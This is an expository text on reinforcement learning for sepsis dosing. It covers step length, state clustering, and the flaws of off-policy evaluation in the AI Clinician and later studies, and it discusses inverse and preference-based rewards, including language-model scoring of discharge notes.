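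Sun and Tang ran the first controlled comparison of one-, two-, four- and eight-hour steps in sepsis, using 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC. They kept the patients the same and scaled the fluid levels to the length of the step. To test a four-hour policy on one-hour records, they repeated its chosen dose level for four steps. Survival earned 100 points and death 0, with no discount in the evaluation, so the scores can be read as estimated percentages of survivors. These are the results for policies that used a fixed estimate of doctors' behaviour, with 95% uncertainty ranges:

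| Length of the policy's steps | Tested on one-hour records | Tested on four-hour records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) | 94.9 (92.7–96.9) |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (94.1–98.0) | 94.9 (92.7–96.8) |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (94.0–99.4) | 94.9 (92.5–96.7) |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (91.6–96.4) | 94.4 (92.0–96.3) |

Doctors scored 94.1. Sun and Tang conclude that one- and two-hour policies performed best and most consistently overall. They give less weight to the four-hour policy's 97.6 because that estimate is based on the equivalent of about 26 patients, roughly half as many as the others in its column. But the ranges within each column overlap, and most include the doctors' score. When Sun and Tang trained a neural network to estimate doctors' behaviour during learning, the two-hour policy scored 93.8 on one-hour records, slightly below the doctors. The study is a good reason to stop treating four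 hours as the default, but it doesn't establish which step length would save more patients.

The test was also largely unable to measure the main advantage of short steps, which is a faster response to changes in the patient. Four-hour records contain no hourly readings, so Sun and Tang had to repeat a one-hour policy's first recommendation for the rest of the window. A policy that would have responded to the fall in pressure at 09:00 could not do so.

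Changing the step length also changes the effect of the discount factor. At 0.99 per step, survival at the end of a 72-hour record is worth about 84 points with four-hour steps but only 49 with one-hour steps. Shorter steps therefore more strongly favor treatments that end the stay quickly. Sun and Tang used a factor of 0.99 in learning, so unless they adjusted it for step length, their policies were also optimized for somewhat different goals.

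Four-hour windows may also explain why the AI Clinician's model often shows surviving patients leaving intensive care while still on a vasopressor. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the model from 20,090 admissions and used it to simulate patients under the learned policy. Of the simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% ended with the patient on a vasopressor, compared with 4.9% in the training records. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs and observe them before they leave intensive care. But because the model uses the highest dose in each window, a patient who needed the drug only briefly at the start of the last window appears to leave while still receiving it. Ji and colleagues suspect that the policy then selects treatments that lead to this apparent route to survival.

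They found that the cut-off after 20 steps is a second cause. At that point, the model moves patients who are still in intensive care straight to survival or death. The state doesn't include the time since the stay began, so the model can't limit these artificial endings to the 20th step. It spreads them over earlier steps too and predicts that patients will leave sooner than they do, an error that shorter steps alone would not fix.

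### A trial on simulated patients

Records can show that two policies differ, but they can't directly show which would do better. Frost and colleagues therefore tested the effect of time steps in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, which American regulators accept as a substitute for animal studies before human trials of some insulin systems. The simulator doesn't model sepsis, but it let the researchers treat simulated patients with each policy and observe the results.

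A separate algorithm simulated a competent but imperfect doctor, adjusting insulin at random intervals of between ten minutes and two hours. Frost and colleagues used its decisions to create one dataset with the original timing, one that treated every ten minutes as a new decision, and others with two-hour and four-hour averages. On each dataset, they trained a policy to imitate the simulated doctor and two more using conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning, which are designed to avoid overrating untried treatments. They tested the policies on virtual patients not used for training.

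With the original timing, both forms of Q-learning clearly outperformed the simulated doctor. With four-hour averages, all three methods did worse than the doctor and scored up to 60% lower than policies trained on the original timing. Yet a standard estimate from the averaged records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times the doctor's, so a researcher with only those records would have thought the policies were excellent.

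Dividing the data into ten-minute steps also gave worse results than keeping the original timing, even when the test allowed a decision every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suggest that frequent decisions give a policy more chances to make a mistake, reach a condition missing from its training data, and then make further mistakes. If they are right, cutting sepsis records into shorter steps will not solve the problem.

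They recommend keeping the real intervals between decisions. The algorithm then learns from this target, in which $\Delta t$ is the time until the next decision and $V(s')$ is the value of the patient's condition at that point:

$$r + \gamma^{\Delta t}\, V(s')$$

A dose that lasts half an hour and one that lasts three hours each count as one decision, but the discount depends on how long each dose lasts. This approach would also suit the unequal windows that Lu and colleagues' repair produces. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies and found that 43 had converted their data to regular time steps, while only one had explicitly modelled irregular intervals between decisions.

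The loss may be larger or smaller in sepsis. The simulated doctor made a decision about every 65 minutes on average, so a four-hour window usually combined three or four of them, while a septic patient's fluids may stay the same for much longer. The simulated doctor's timing was also random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates. Schulam and Saria's experiment suggests that this link between condition and treatment could make averaging more harmful.

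### Sorting patients into states

After dividing a stay into time steps, researchers following the AI Clinician's method group the steps into states with a clustering algorithm. The algorithm starts with a set number of random centres, assigns each step to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the assignment and averaging until the groups stop changing. Different starting centres can produce different groups, and the procedure includes no check that the members of a group need the same treatment.

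To test how much this matters, Gottesman and colleagues sorted sepsis patients into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times with new random starting points. On average, the new policies recommended the same treatment as the first one 26% of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original policy fell to 14%. Picking at random among 25 equally likely treatments would give 4%. A neighbouring dose level presumably counted as a disagreement, so some of these differences may be medically small. Even so, the patients, the reward and the learning method were the same every time, so the recommended dose depended partly on a random starting point.

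Blood pressure accounts for only a few of the 47 features in these data, so patients with very different pressures can end up in the same cluster if their other readings are similar. Clusters also don't capture trends unless researchers add them. Jeter and colleagues pointed out that the AI Clinician's model uses only the current state and the next, so it can't distinguish a patient whose pressure is falling through 66 from one whose pressure is rising through it.

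When a state combines patients who differ in severity, the learned policy tends to withhold treatment, because doctors can still see those differences and treat sicker patients more often. Suppose a state contains 700 very sick patients and 100 who are much better, and doctors leave 70 patients in each group untreated. Of the untreated patients, 7 of the very sick and 63 of the healthier ones survive, so survival without treatment is 50%. Of the treated patients, 40% of the very sick and 90% of the healthier ones survive, or about 42% overall. The algorithm therefore recommends no treatment. If doctors followed that advice for all 800 patients, 20% would survive, compared with about 46% if they treated everyone.

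This difference may be visible in the original readings, unlike a weak heart that nobody recorded. Liu and colleagues found this bias towards inaction in their own sepsis models and reduced it by giving more weight in the clustering to measurements related to treatment and outcome.

More patients would not help if the states stayed the same. In *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove a general result about merged records for a single decision. It implies that, for a policy that depends only on the merged state, the records determine the policy's value only if doctors were equally likely to give the recommended treatment to all patients in the same state. In the example, doctors left 10% of the sick patients and 70% of the others untreated. An analyst who knew those percentages, but not which group each patient belonged to, could conclude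 only that between 12.5% and 87.5% of patients would survive without treatment, however many records there were in the same proportions.

Sepsis researchers usually still have the original readings, so they can separate the groups again. But smaller states contain fewer patients for each treatment, which brings back the errors caused by having very few patients. Neural networks avoid fixed clusters by learning their own summary of the patient's history, but Lu and colleagues found that the choice of network can also change the advice. For patients with SOFA scores below 5, their networks recommended vasopressors five to seven times as often as doctors gave them. The networks also rarely recommended the maximum doses that doctors commonly gave high-risk patients.

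## Why can a policy look better than clinicians on past records when it is not?

The AI Clinician's lead over doctors, 84.5 points against 56.9, comes from off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's value from records of other people's decisions. Confounding and poorly chosen states distort these estimates, just as they distort learning. An estimate may also depend on far fewer patients than the records contain.

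### Reweighting the patients whose doctors agreed

A stay of two steps is enough to show how importance sampling, the method behind the 84.5, gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy advises. A patient starts in state $s_0$, receives treatment $a_0$, moves to state $s_1$, receives $a_1$, and then survives or dies. If $\pi_b$ is the clinicians' policy, the probability of this stay is:

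$$p(s_0)\;\pi_b(a_0|s_0)\;T(s_1,s_0,a_0)\;\pi_b(a_1|s_1)\;T(\text{end},s_1,a_1)$$

Under the learned policy $\pi_e$ the probability is the same, except that $\pi_e$ replaces $\pi_b$. Dividing the second probability by the first cancels every term that describes the illness and leaves the patient's *weight*:

$$w = \frac{\pi_e(a_0|s_0)}{\pi_b(a_0|s_0)} \times \frac{\pi_e(a_1|s_1)}{\pi_b(a_1|s_1)}$$

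The analyst therefore needs to know how often doctors choose each treatment, but not how the treatments work. The basic estimate of the policy's value multiplies each patient's return by the weight and averages over all $N$ patients. The weighted form divides by the total weight instead:

$$\hat V_{\text{basic}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n w_n R_n \qquad\qquad \hat V_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_n w_n R_n}{\sum_n w_n}$$

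Suppose 100 patients each go through two steps, and at each step half the doctors choose the treatment the policy recommends. About 25 patients receive the recommended treatment both times. Each of these patients has a weight of $1/(0.5 \times 0.5) = 4$, and the other 75 have a weight of zero. If 20 of the 25 survive, and the return is +100 for survival and −100 for death, both formulas give an estimate of 60.

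Now suppose that 30 patients happen to match instead of 25, and all of them survive. The basic estimate is then 120, although no policy can be worth more than 100. The weighted estimate is 100. Gottesman and colleagues found in 2018 that basic estimates for sepsis fell outside the possible range by many orders of magnitude, which is why researchers in this field usually prefer the weighted form.

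The weighted form keeps the estimate within the range of possible returns, but it is biased when few patients match. If only one patient matched, the estimate would be that patient's return. In their 2019 reply to critics, Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge the bias and defend the method as consistent, meaning its estimates approach the true value as the number of records grows. Consistency does not ensure an accurate estimate when few records are usable.

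### How one patient can decide the result

If a policy recommends only one treatment at each step, the evaluation gives zero weight to every patient whose doctor departed from it even once. To keep more patients in the calculation, Komorowski and colleagues evaluated a softened version of the AI Clinician, which gives the recommended treatment 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% over the 24 alternatives.

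This helps less than it seems to. Suppose there are 1,000 patients with 14 steps each, and that 70% of doctors would normally choose the recommended treatment:

| What the doctors did | Patients | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation at all 14 steps | 100 | 128 | 34% |
| The same, but at two steps only 5% of doctors would have done so | 1 | 25,100 | 66% |
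| Departed from it once, choosing what 30% of doctors choose | 899 | 0.13 | 0.3% |

One patient has two-thirds of the weight because a patient's weight is multiplied by $0.99/0.05 \approx 20$ each time clinicians give a treatment that the policy recommends but they rarely choose. With 80% of the other patients surviving, the policy's estimated value is about 86 if this patient survives and about −46 if not.

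The *effective sample size* measures this loss of information. It is the number of equally weighted patients who would carry as much information as the weighted records do:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

In the example it is 2.3. The analyst has 1,000 patients but the information of two or three.

In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues tested a learned policy on the records of 3,855 sepsis patients held back from training. On average, only 25 of these patients had a nonzero weight. In their 2019 guidelines, they described the effective sample size as "only a few dozen". The formula would give a figure below 25, since the 25 patients' weights probably differed.

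Those 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for the whole group. The longer the stay, the more chances doctors have to depart from the policy. If doctors follow the policy 70% of the time, independently at each step, about 24% of four-step stays match it throughout, but only 0.7% of 14-step stays do. An estimate of how well the policy manages sepsis over three days therefore depends mainly on patients whose records ended within about 15 hours.

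Staying close to usual practice helps only a little. Gottesman and colleagues tested a policy that always gives the treatment doctors choose most often in each state. It matched the care given to 167 of the 3,855 patients, whose stays averaged six steps.

Some researchers suggest evaluating policies that offer several acceptable treatments. If a policy ruled out only the rarest choices, which together make up 10% of doctors' decisions, about 23% of 14-step stays would match it at every step. However, such a policy would change little about how doctors treat patients.

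### What 84.5 points would mean in lives

A value is easier to judge after converting it into deaths. For a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, Gottesman and colleagues give an approximation in which $T$ is the average number of steps and $m$ is mortality:

$$V \approx \gamma^{T}\,(100 - 200m)$$

The AI Clinician's discount factor is 0.99 and its records average about 14 steps, so $\gamma^T \approx 0.869$. Dividing the doctors' value of 56.9 by 0.869 gives about 65.5, which implies that about 17% of patients died. This is close to the 16.4% who died in hospital in the American test database, so the doctors' figure is believable.

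For the policy, $84.5/0.869 \approx 97.3$, which implies a mortality of about 1.4%. If that figure were right, the AI Clinician would prevent more than nine in ten sepsis deaths by changing the doses of two treatments, yet large dosing trials found little or no difference.

Komorowski and colleagues did not publish these mortality figures. The conversion is approximate because it takes the average of 14 steps from MIMIC and treats all stays as equally long. But even if the average were only ten steps, a value of 84.5 would imply that about 3% of patients die. Faster recovery can't explain the gap either, because with 17% mortality the value could not exceed about 66 even if every reward arrived immediately.

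Another clue is that the uncertainty range closely matches the returns of individual survivors. Komorowski and colleagues resampled the patients at random 2,000 times and recalculated the policy's estimated value each time. The middle half of the results ran from 84.3 to 87.7. A single survivor with a full 18-step record has a return of 84.3, and one with 14 steps has a return of 87.8.

They then repeated the test with slow laboratory results delayed by four hours, because doctors would not have had them immediately. The median was 85.1, and the middle half ran from 85.1 to 86.0. These two values match the returns of a single survivor with 17 steps and a single survivor with 16 steps, respectively.

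An average over hundreds of patients, some of whom died, would be unlikely to fall so close to these values so often by coincidence. It is more likely that one or two survivors had nearly all the weight in many of the redrawn samples. The range would then be narrow because survivors' returns are similar, not because there is much evidence for the policy.

### The best of 500 models

Komorowski and colleagues calculated a cautious lower bound on the value of each of their 500 candidate policies and chose the one with the highest bound.

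Choosing the policy with the highest estimated value favours policies whose estimates are too high by chance, just as choosing the treatment with the highest estimate in a state favours treatments with the same error. If all 500 policies had a true value of 57 and their estimates had independent chance errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest estimate would be about 72. Using a lower bound reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a bound that is right 95% of the time is too high for about 25 policies in 500, and the selection favours those policies.

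The researchers reported that once they had built enough models, the best policy's lower bound reliably exceeded the upper bound for doctors. This is not reassuring, because they picked the best of many policies instead of fixing one in advance. The highest of many estimates tends to rise with the number of candidates, even if no candidate is better than the others.

The chosen policy was tested on patients from other hospitals. This helps rule out a good score due to chance, since a policy that happened to suit a few patients in Boston would have no special advantage elsewhere. But it doesn't protect against a fault in the estimation method. If the estimator overrates policies that doctors follow mainly in healthier patients, it will do so in both databases.

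In another check, which was less favourable, they kept one policy fixed and estimated the doctors' habits in 500 ways, each with a different clustering of patients. The policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in 66.4% of these estimates. In the remaining third, grouping the same patients differently removed the policy's clear lead.

### Why giving no drugs outscored the doctors

For comparison, Komorowski and colleagues evaluated a policy that never gives fluid or vasopressors. It scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. Jeter and colleagues wrote that this result "does not pass the smell test" and suspected a fault in either the model or the evaluation.

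Komorowski and colleagues replied that the no-drug policy's score is not comparable with the others because weighting discards patients who received either drug, leaving only the healthiest. Gottesman and colleagues gave the same explanation for the same pattern in their own data, where never treating anyone appeared to beat every other policy under one weighted estimator.

Both sides therefore agree that the score is wrong. They disagree about whether the same fault affects the AI Clinician's score. An example shows why it might:

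| Patients | Number | Left untreated by doctors | Deaths if treated | Deaths if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 500 | 450 | 4% | 4% |
| Severely ill | 500 | 50 | 50% | 70% |

Under the doctors' care, 28% of these patients die, and 37% would die if nobody received treatment. When the states separate mild from severe illness, each untreated severe patient gets a weight of 10 and each untreated mild patient a weight of 1.1. The weighted estimate is then 37% mortality, which is correct, so importance sampling can accurately evaluate a policy of giving no drugs even though untreated patients are healthier on average.

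If the states mix the two groups, every untreated patient gets a weight of 2, and the estimate is about 11%. Withholding treatment then appears to prevent 17 deaths per hundred patients, when it would actually cause nine more. The estimate can also fail when the records contain no severely ill patients who went untreated throughout a long stay, because weighting can't make up for missing patients.

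The high score for giving no drugs therefore suggests that the states hide differences in severity, that the records contain too few comparable patients, or both. The AI Clinician's score comes from the same states and records, so either fault could affect it too.

Komorowski and colleagues point to their policy's higher vasopressor doses. They also argue that the doctors' behaviour is closer to giving no drugs than the AI Clinician's is, yet the doctors have the lowest score of the three. But the doctors' score covers all the patients they treated, including those who died despite good care, so patient selection can't raise it, whereas it can raise the other two scores. Jeter and colleagues are right to distrust the evaluation, although a bad evaluation doesn't show that the AI Clinician's advice is bad.

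### Lower mortality when the doses matched

Komorowski and colleagues also made a more direct comparison. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and it rose as doses departed from the recommendation in either direction. A graph of mortality against the difference in dose is U-shaped, with its lowest point where the difference is zero.

Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for a policy they had learned from MIMIC and found the same U. They also found a U for a policy that picks treatments at random and for one that never treats anyone. For vasopressors, the three curves were practically indistinguishable, so the shape can't be evidence that a policy is good.

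This is partly because of how researchers group doses. Doctors give many small doses and a few very large ones, so when each level contains a quarter of the doses, all but the highest level are small on the scale of the graph. In the AI Clinician's scheme, for example, the first three levels of fluid above zero are all below 530 mL, while the graph covers differences of more than a litre. Unless a policy recommends the top level, the difference between the actual and recommended dose is therefore roughly the dose the doctor gave. Mortality then rises with that difference whatever the policy recommended, because of confounding by severity.

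Clinicians' doses are also most likely to match the policy's in patients who need little treatment. In the American database, vasopressor doses closely matched the recommendation 58% of the time, but patients were on vasopressors only 17% of the time. At least 41 of those 58 percentage points must therefore come from periods when the patient received no vasopressor. As expected, such patients usually survived.

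Gottesman and colleagues considered ways to fix the graph, such as using dose levels of equal width, but nearly all patients would then fall into the lowest levels, leaving very few severe cases in the others. They recommend avoiding this kind of comparison and asking clinicians to examine the policy's advice instead.

### Estimates that don't need whole stays to match

Other methods use more of the data but rely on stronger assumptions about how patients respond to treatment. *Model-based evaluation* estimates a policy's value by simulating patients with a model such as the AI Clinician's table of probabilities. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) warns that such estimates can be too optimistic when a policy often chooses treatments supported by few records.

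Komorowski and colleagues checked their model by simulating the doctors' own policy. Predicted mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data, and simulated stays averaged 14.51 steps, against 14.42. This check is useful for finding programming errors, but it is weak evidence about the new policy. The researchers calculated the model's probabilities from the doctors' treatments, so the model should reproduce the average result of those treatments, but it can still be badly wrong about a dose that only eight patients received.

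*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids simulation. A neural network learns to predict the return of each treatment, on the assumption that the policy under evaluation makes every later decision. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* uses it with this training error, which the network repeatedly adjusts its predictions to reduce:

$$\Big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma\,Q_{\text{target}}(s',\pi(s'))\Big)^2$$

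Here $Q_{\text{target}}$ is a copy of the network that supplies the estimate for the next step. The treatment $a$ is what the doctor gave, but $\pi(s')$ is what the policy would give next. The evaluation can therefore use each four-hour step even if the doctor later departed from the policy. But if doctors never gave $\pi(s')$ to patients in that condition, the network has to extrapolate its value, as it does when the policy is learned. A policy chosen because of overestimates may therefore get a high score from a similar network trained on similar records.

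*Doubly robust* estimators use weights to correct a model's predictions. Suppose the model predicts a return of 80 for the recommended treatment, but the half of patients who received it had an average return of 60. Each of those patients has a weight of 2, so the average correction across all patients is $0.5 \times 2 \times (60-80) = -20$, and the final estimate is $80 - 20 = 60$. The weights, if they are right, correct a bad model. If the model is right, its errors average zero, so bad weights cause no systematic error. When both are wrong, the estimate may still be biased.

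| Method | What has to be right | Typical problem in sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | Estimates of how often doctors choose each treatment | A few patients, often with short stays, decide the result |
| Model-based evaluation | Predictions of how patients change after each treatment | Too optimistic about rare treatments |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Predicted returns for every treatment the policy would choose | Guesses about treatments that doctors rarely gave |
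| Doubly robust | Either the weights or the predictions | Both may be wrong |

Confounding can bias all four. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) considers confounding likely in the MIMIC sepsis data, because doctors probably used information missing from the database. Reporting several estimates, as *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy* does, can expose errors that affect one method more than another. But it can't rule out confounding, because confounding may push all the estimates in the same direction.

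Whether a policy appears to beat doctors can depend on the method used to evaluate it. Gottesman and colleagues randomly split their patients into training and test groups 50 times and scored the learned policy with several estimators. With their discount factor of 0.95, the doctors' value was about 30 and zero mortality would be worth about 50. The model-based estimate for the learned policy was about 70, which would require no deaths and stays of roughly half the usual length. A weighted doubly robust estimator also favoured the learned policy, but it uses the model and shares some of its overestimation. The apparent advantage disappeared with a weighted estimator that used no model.

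### Random doses against doctors

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested how far such results depend on the researchers' choices. They trained policies on MIMIC sepsis data and scored ten policies on 13 groups of patients, using nine measures and three rewards. With five training runs each, this came to 17,550 evaluations. The policies included simple ones that no doctor would use, such as giving random doses or giving everyone the maximum dose.

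These are some of the results for the reward based on the early-warning score NEWS2. Returns are negative, and values closer to zero are better. The doctors' actual return was −4.39.

| Policy | Weighted estimate | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Maximum doses for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Network trained to imitate doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
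| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |

With the weighted estimate, random doses scored better than the doctors and nearly as well as the best of these learned policies. With the doubly robust estimate, giving everyone the maximum dose scored almost perfectly, which no plausible theory can explain. Random dosing might do no harm, given the evidence from Park and colleagues that ordinary differences in dose have little visible effect, but then it should roughly tie with the doctors, not beat them.

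The network trained to imitate doctors is an even simpler test, because it should score near the doctors' −4.39. The weighted estimate of its score is close, at −4.22, but the doubly robust estimate is far off, at −0.36. This suggests that the doubly robust method was failing even before anyone used it on a policy that differs from what the doctors did.

Luo and colleagues traced part of the problem to the estimates of how likely doctors were to give each treatment. Importance sampling divides by the probability of the treatment the doctor gave, so patients with improbable treatments get the largest weights. The network that predicted doctors' choices also made its largest errors on those treatments. If the true probability is 4% and the network estimates 2%, the weight is twice what it should be, and three such errors in one stay make it eight times what it should be.

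The researchers tried a standard correction that adjusts a network's probabilities to match how often its predictions are right. It moved more of the probabilities towards 0 and 1, which made the largest weights even larger, and some of the simple policies still scored higher than the clinicians. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy* instead mixes a small amount of random choice into the estimated clinicians' policy. This keeps the probabilities away from zero and limits the largest weights, but it also adds a small, deliberate error to the estimate of clinicians' behaviour.

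A policy could also score well while its advice barely resembled what doctors did. The deep Q-network had the best score in the table under both estimators, but its agreement with doctors was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.31 for the imitating network. The ranking of learned policies changed with the reward. The deep Q-network came first most often with the NEWS2 reward, conservative Q-learning with a survival reward, and imitation beat every reinforcement learning method with a reward based on SOFA.

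Luo and colleagues found a more hopeful result for patients whose risk fluctuated but fell quickly. Conservative Q-learning scored −1.90 on the weighted estimate, compared with −3.41 for the doctors, and it agreed with the doctors' choices slightly more than the imitating network did. They see this as a sign that reinforcement learning could help particular patients. But random doses scored −3.14 in the same group, again better than the doctors, so the estimator is unreliable even here.

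### A lead that disappears in difficult cases

An average over all patients can also hide where a policy does badly. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a system trained on 21,065 patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database. The system compares each patient with similar past patients, predicts the risk of death in hospital under 12 treatment plans, and recommends the plan with the lowest predicted risk.

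On 6,928 other patients, the system scored 2.97 points higher than doctors by the weighted estimate, with an uncertainty range of 1.22 to 4.61. The score combined the outcome at discharge with changes in severity during the stay. The system was also closer to usual practice than many learned policies, matching doctors' choices 67.6% of the time for fluid and diuretics and 90.5% for vasopressors.

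The researchers then looked separately at several kinds of complex case:

| Patients | System's lead over doctors | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.97 | 1.22 to 4.61 |
| Reasonable treatments varied widely | −1.43 | −4.21 to 1.83 |
| Abnormal readings in several organ systems | −2.98 | −6.24 to 1.38 |
| Many reasonable treatments | −1.70 | −4.97 to 3.72 |
| High SOFA score | 2.37 | −1.28 to 5.37 |

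No single negative result is clear enough to show that the system was worse than doctors. But the system did significantly worse for patients with widely varying treatments and those with several abnormal organ systems than for everyone else. Severity alone doesn't seem to explain this, since the system's lead over doctors among patients with high SOFA scores was close to its overall lead.

These estimates have the usual weaknesses of weighting, and dividing patients into groups leaves even fewer matching stays in each. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore added a test that didn't use weights. Five sepsis experts rated the possible treatments for a set of complex cases before other doctors saw them. Always following the system would have led to an optimal choice 31.8% of the time, compared with 47.1% for doctors working without it. The cases were few and deliberately difficult, so they can't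 show that the system is worse than doctors in general. But they support the subgroup results, which suggest that the system's overall lead doesn't extend to the patients for whom doctors would most want advice.

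## Can clinicians' judgement be put into the reward?

If experts can identify good treatment where a learned policy can't, their judgement could help shape the policy from the start. Designers have tried inferring a reward from the treatments doctors chose, and learning one from judgements about which patients had the better course. They can also keep a reward based only on survival, have the algorithm list treatments that score about equally well, and let the doctor choose among them.

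### Working backwards from treatment

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds the best policy for it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with a policy, in this case the doctors' recorded treatment, and searches for a reward that would make it the best one. If $\pi_b$ is the clinicians' policy and $V_r$ is a policy's value under reward $r$, the condition is:

$$V_r^{\pi_b} \ge V_r^{\pi} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

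Suppose doctors keep increasing norepinephrine until MAP reaches 65 and then hold the dose. A reward that rises with pressure up to 65 and deducts a little for the drug would explain this behaviour.

Many different rewards would make clinicians' treatment decisions optimal. A reward of zero for everything does, because every policy is then equally good. Adding a potential-based term to any reward that meets this condition produces another that does. Researchers therefore need further assumptions, for instance that clinicians choose a treatment more often the higher its expected return.

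*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, by Tan and colleagues, raises a more basic problem, which is that the classical method assumes doctors' treatment is close to optimal, although doctors' expertise and hospitals' protocols vary. In the OPTPRESS trial, for example, blood pressures in the control group ran above target, so an algorithm that took the vasopressor doses in that group as optimal would infer that doctors value higher pressure. Its policy would then aim for higher pressure in older patients, which is the direction the trial found harmful. Likewise, if doctors turned off a vasopressor in a dying patient, the algorithm would infer that they wanted low blood pressure.

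An inferred reward can still improve on practice when doctors' mistakes are occasional, but it can make outcomes worse when most doctors make the same mistake. Suppose 85% of patients survive with treatment A and 80% with treatment B. If 70% of doctors choose A, average survival is 83.5%. If the algorithm infers that doctors are aiming for A, its policy gives A to everyone and survival rises to 85%. But if 70% of doctors choose B, average survival is 81.5%, and a policy that gives B to everyone lowers it to 80%.

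### Comparing whole courses of illness

A *preference-based* reward does not require doctors to have treated their patients well. It requires someone to judge, for many pairs of patients, whose course was better. The algorithm then fits a reward that gives the better course the higher total. Most methods connect the two with the Bradley–Terry model. If $R(A)$ is the sum of the rewards over patient A's stay, the predicted probability that a judge prefers A's course to B's is:

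$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Suppose patients A and B both survive, so a survival reward would give them the same score, but A goes home after a week and B leaves hospital dependent on dialysis. A reviewer prefers A's course. Before training on this pair, the reward network gives A's three steps 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, a total of 1.5, and B's three steps 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, a total of 0. The predicted probability that the reviewer prefers A is therefore $e^{1.5}/(e^{1.5}+1) \approx 0.82$. Training adjusts the network to raise this probability. If the totals had been swapped, the prediction would have been 0.18 and the correction much larger.

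The reviewer doesn't say which dose made A's course better, so the network must infer from thousands of pairs which conditions and doses tend to occur in the better courses. This produces a reward for every four-hour step, but the reward is still based on one judgement per patient, just as a survival reward is based on one outcome per patient.

### A reward from discharge notes

Paying doctors to compare thousands of patients would be expensive, so Tan and colleagues used the summaries that doctors already write when a patient leaves hospital or dies. They took 25,370 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV and had a large language model, GPT-OSS-120B, score each summary:

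| Score | Course of illness |
|---|---|
| 1 | Death after a rapid collapse that treatment might have prevented |
| 2 | Death after a long or largely irreversible decline |
| 3 | Survival with severe lasting damage, or close to death |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

The model also rated, from 0 to 1, how much each summary revealed about sepsis treatment. Three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries. The model gave the same score as a clinician 72% of the time, and two clinicians agreed 74% of the time.

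A patient with a higher score then counts as preferred to one with a lower score. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

$$w \log\!\left(1 + e^{\,m - (R(A) - R(B))}\right), \qquad w = \Delta\,\eta_A\,\eta_B$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores, and $\eta_A$ and $\eta_B$ are the relevance ratings. The margin $m$ grows with $\Delta$, so patients whose scores are further apart need totals that are further apart. If A scored 5 and B scored 3, with relevance ratings of 0.9 and 0.8, the weight is $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 1.44$. If A's total is 1.5 higher than B's and the margin is 1, the loss is 0.68. Without the margin, the loss would be 0.29, and training would do less to widen the difference between the totals.

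The scale contains value judgements from the researchers' instructions, not from the doctors who wrote the notes. A patient with metastatic cancer who dies slowly usually scores 2, while a healthier patient who collapses on the first day usually scores 1, although neither score provides much information about the doses. Discharge to a hospice strongly favours a 3, even when it is what the patient wanted.

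The pairs also compare different patients. Tan and colleagues required a minimum gap in score but do not describe matching patients by how sick they were at the start, so confounding by severity can enter the reward. If sicker patients receive more vasopressor and end up with worse summaries, the network may learn to penalise the drug. The learned reward did penalise higher doses of both treatments in patients with a SOFA score below 5, but in those with a score above 15 it favoured moderate doses over minimal ones. It therefore did not repeat the pattern of withholding treatment from the sickest.

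### The policy that went with faster recovery

Tan and colleagues trained every policy with the same version of conservative Q-learning, network design and settings to isolate the effect of the reward. The comparison rewards were survival alone, survival with SOFA and lactate, and survival with the NEWS2 early-warning score. They also included a policy that picks doses at random.

Because each policy maximises a different reward, their estimated values can't be compared. The researchers instead measured how far each patient's actual doses were from the recommended ones. They then tested whether patients with larger distances did worse, after adjusting for age, other illnesses and several measures of initial severity. The table gives the change that went with one standard deviation more distance from each policy:

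| Outcome | Notes | Survival only | SOFA and lactate | NEWS2 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days alive without organ support, out of 7 | −0.84 | −0.62 | −0.64 | −0.49 | +0.21 |
| Hours until shock resolved | +7.8 | +5.1 | +5.4 | +6.5 | −4.2 |
| Discharge destination, from 0 (death or hospice) to 7 (home) | −0.47 | −0.33 | −0.38 | −0.30 | +0.06 |
| Odds of death in hospital | ×1.62 | ×1.65 | ×1.65 | ×1.36 | ×0.99 |

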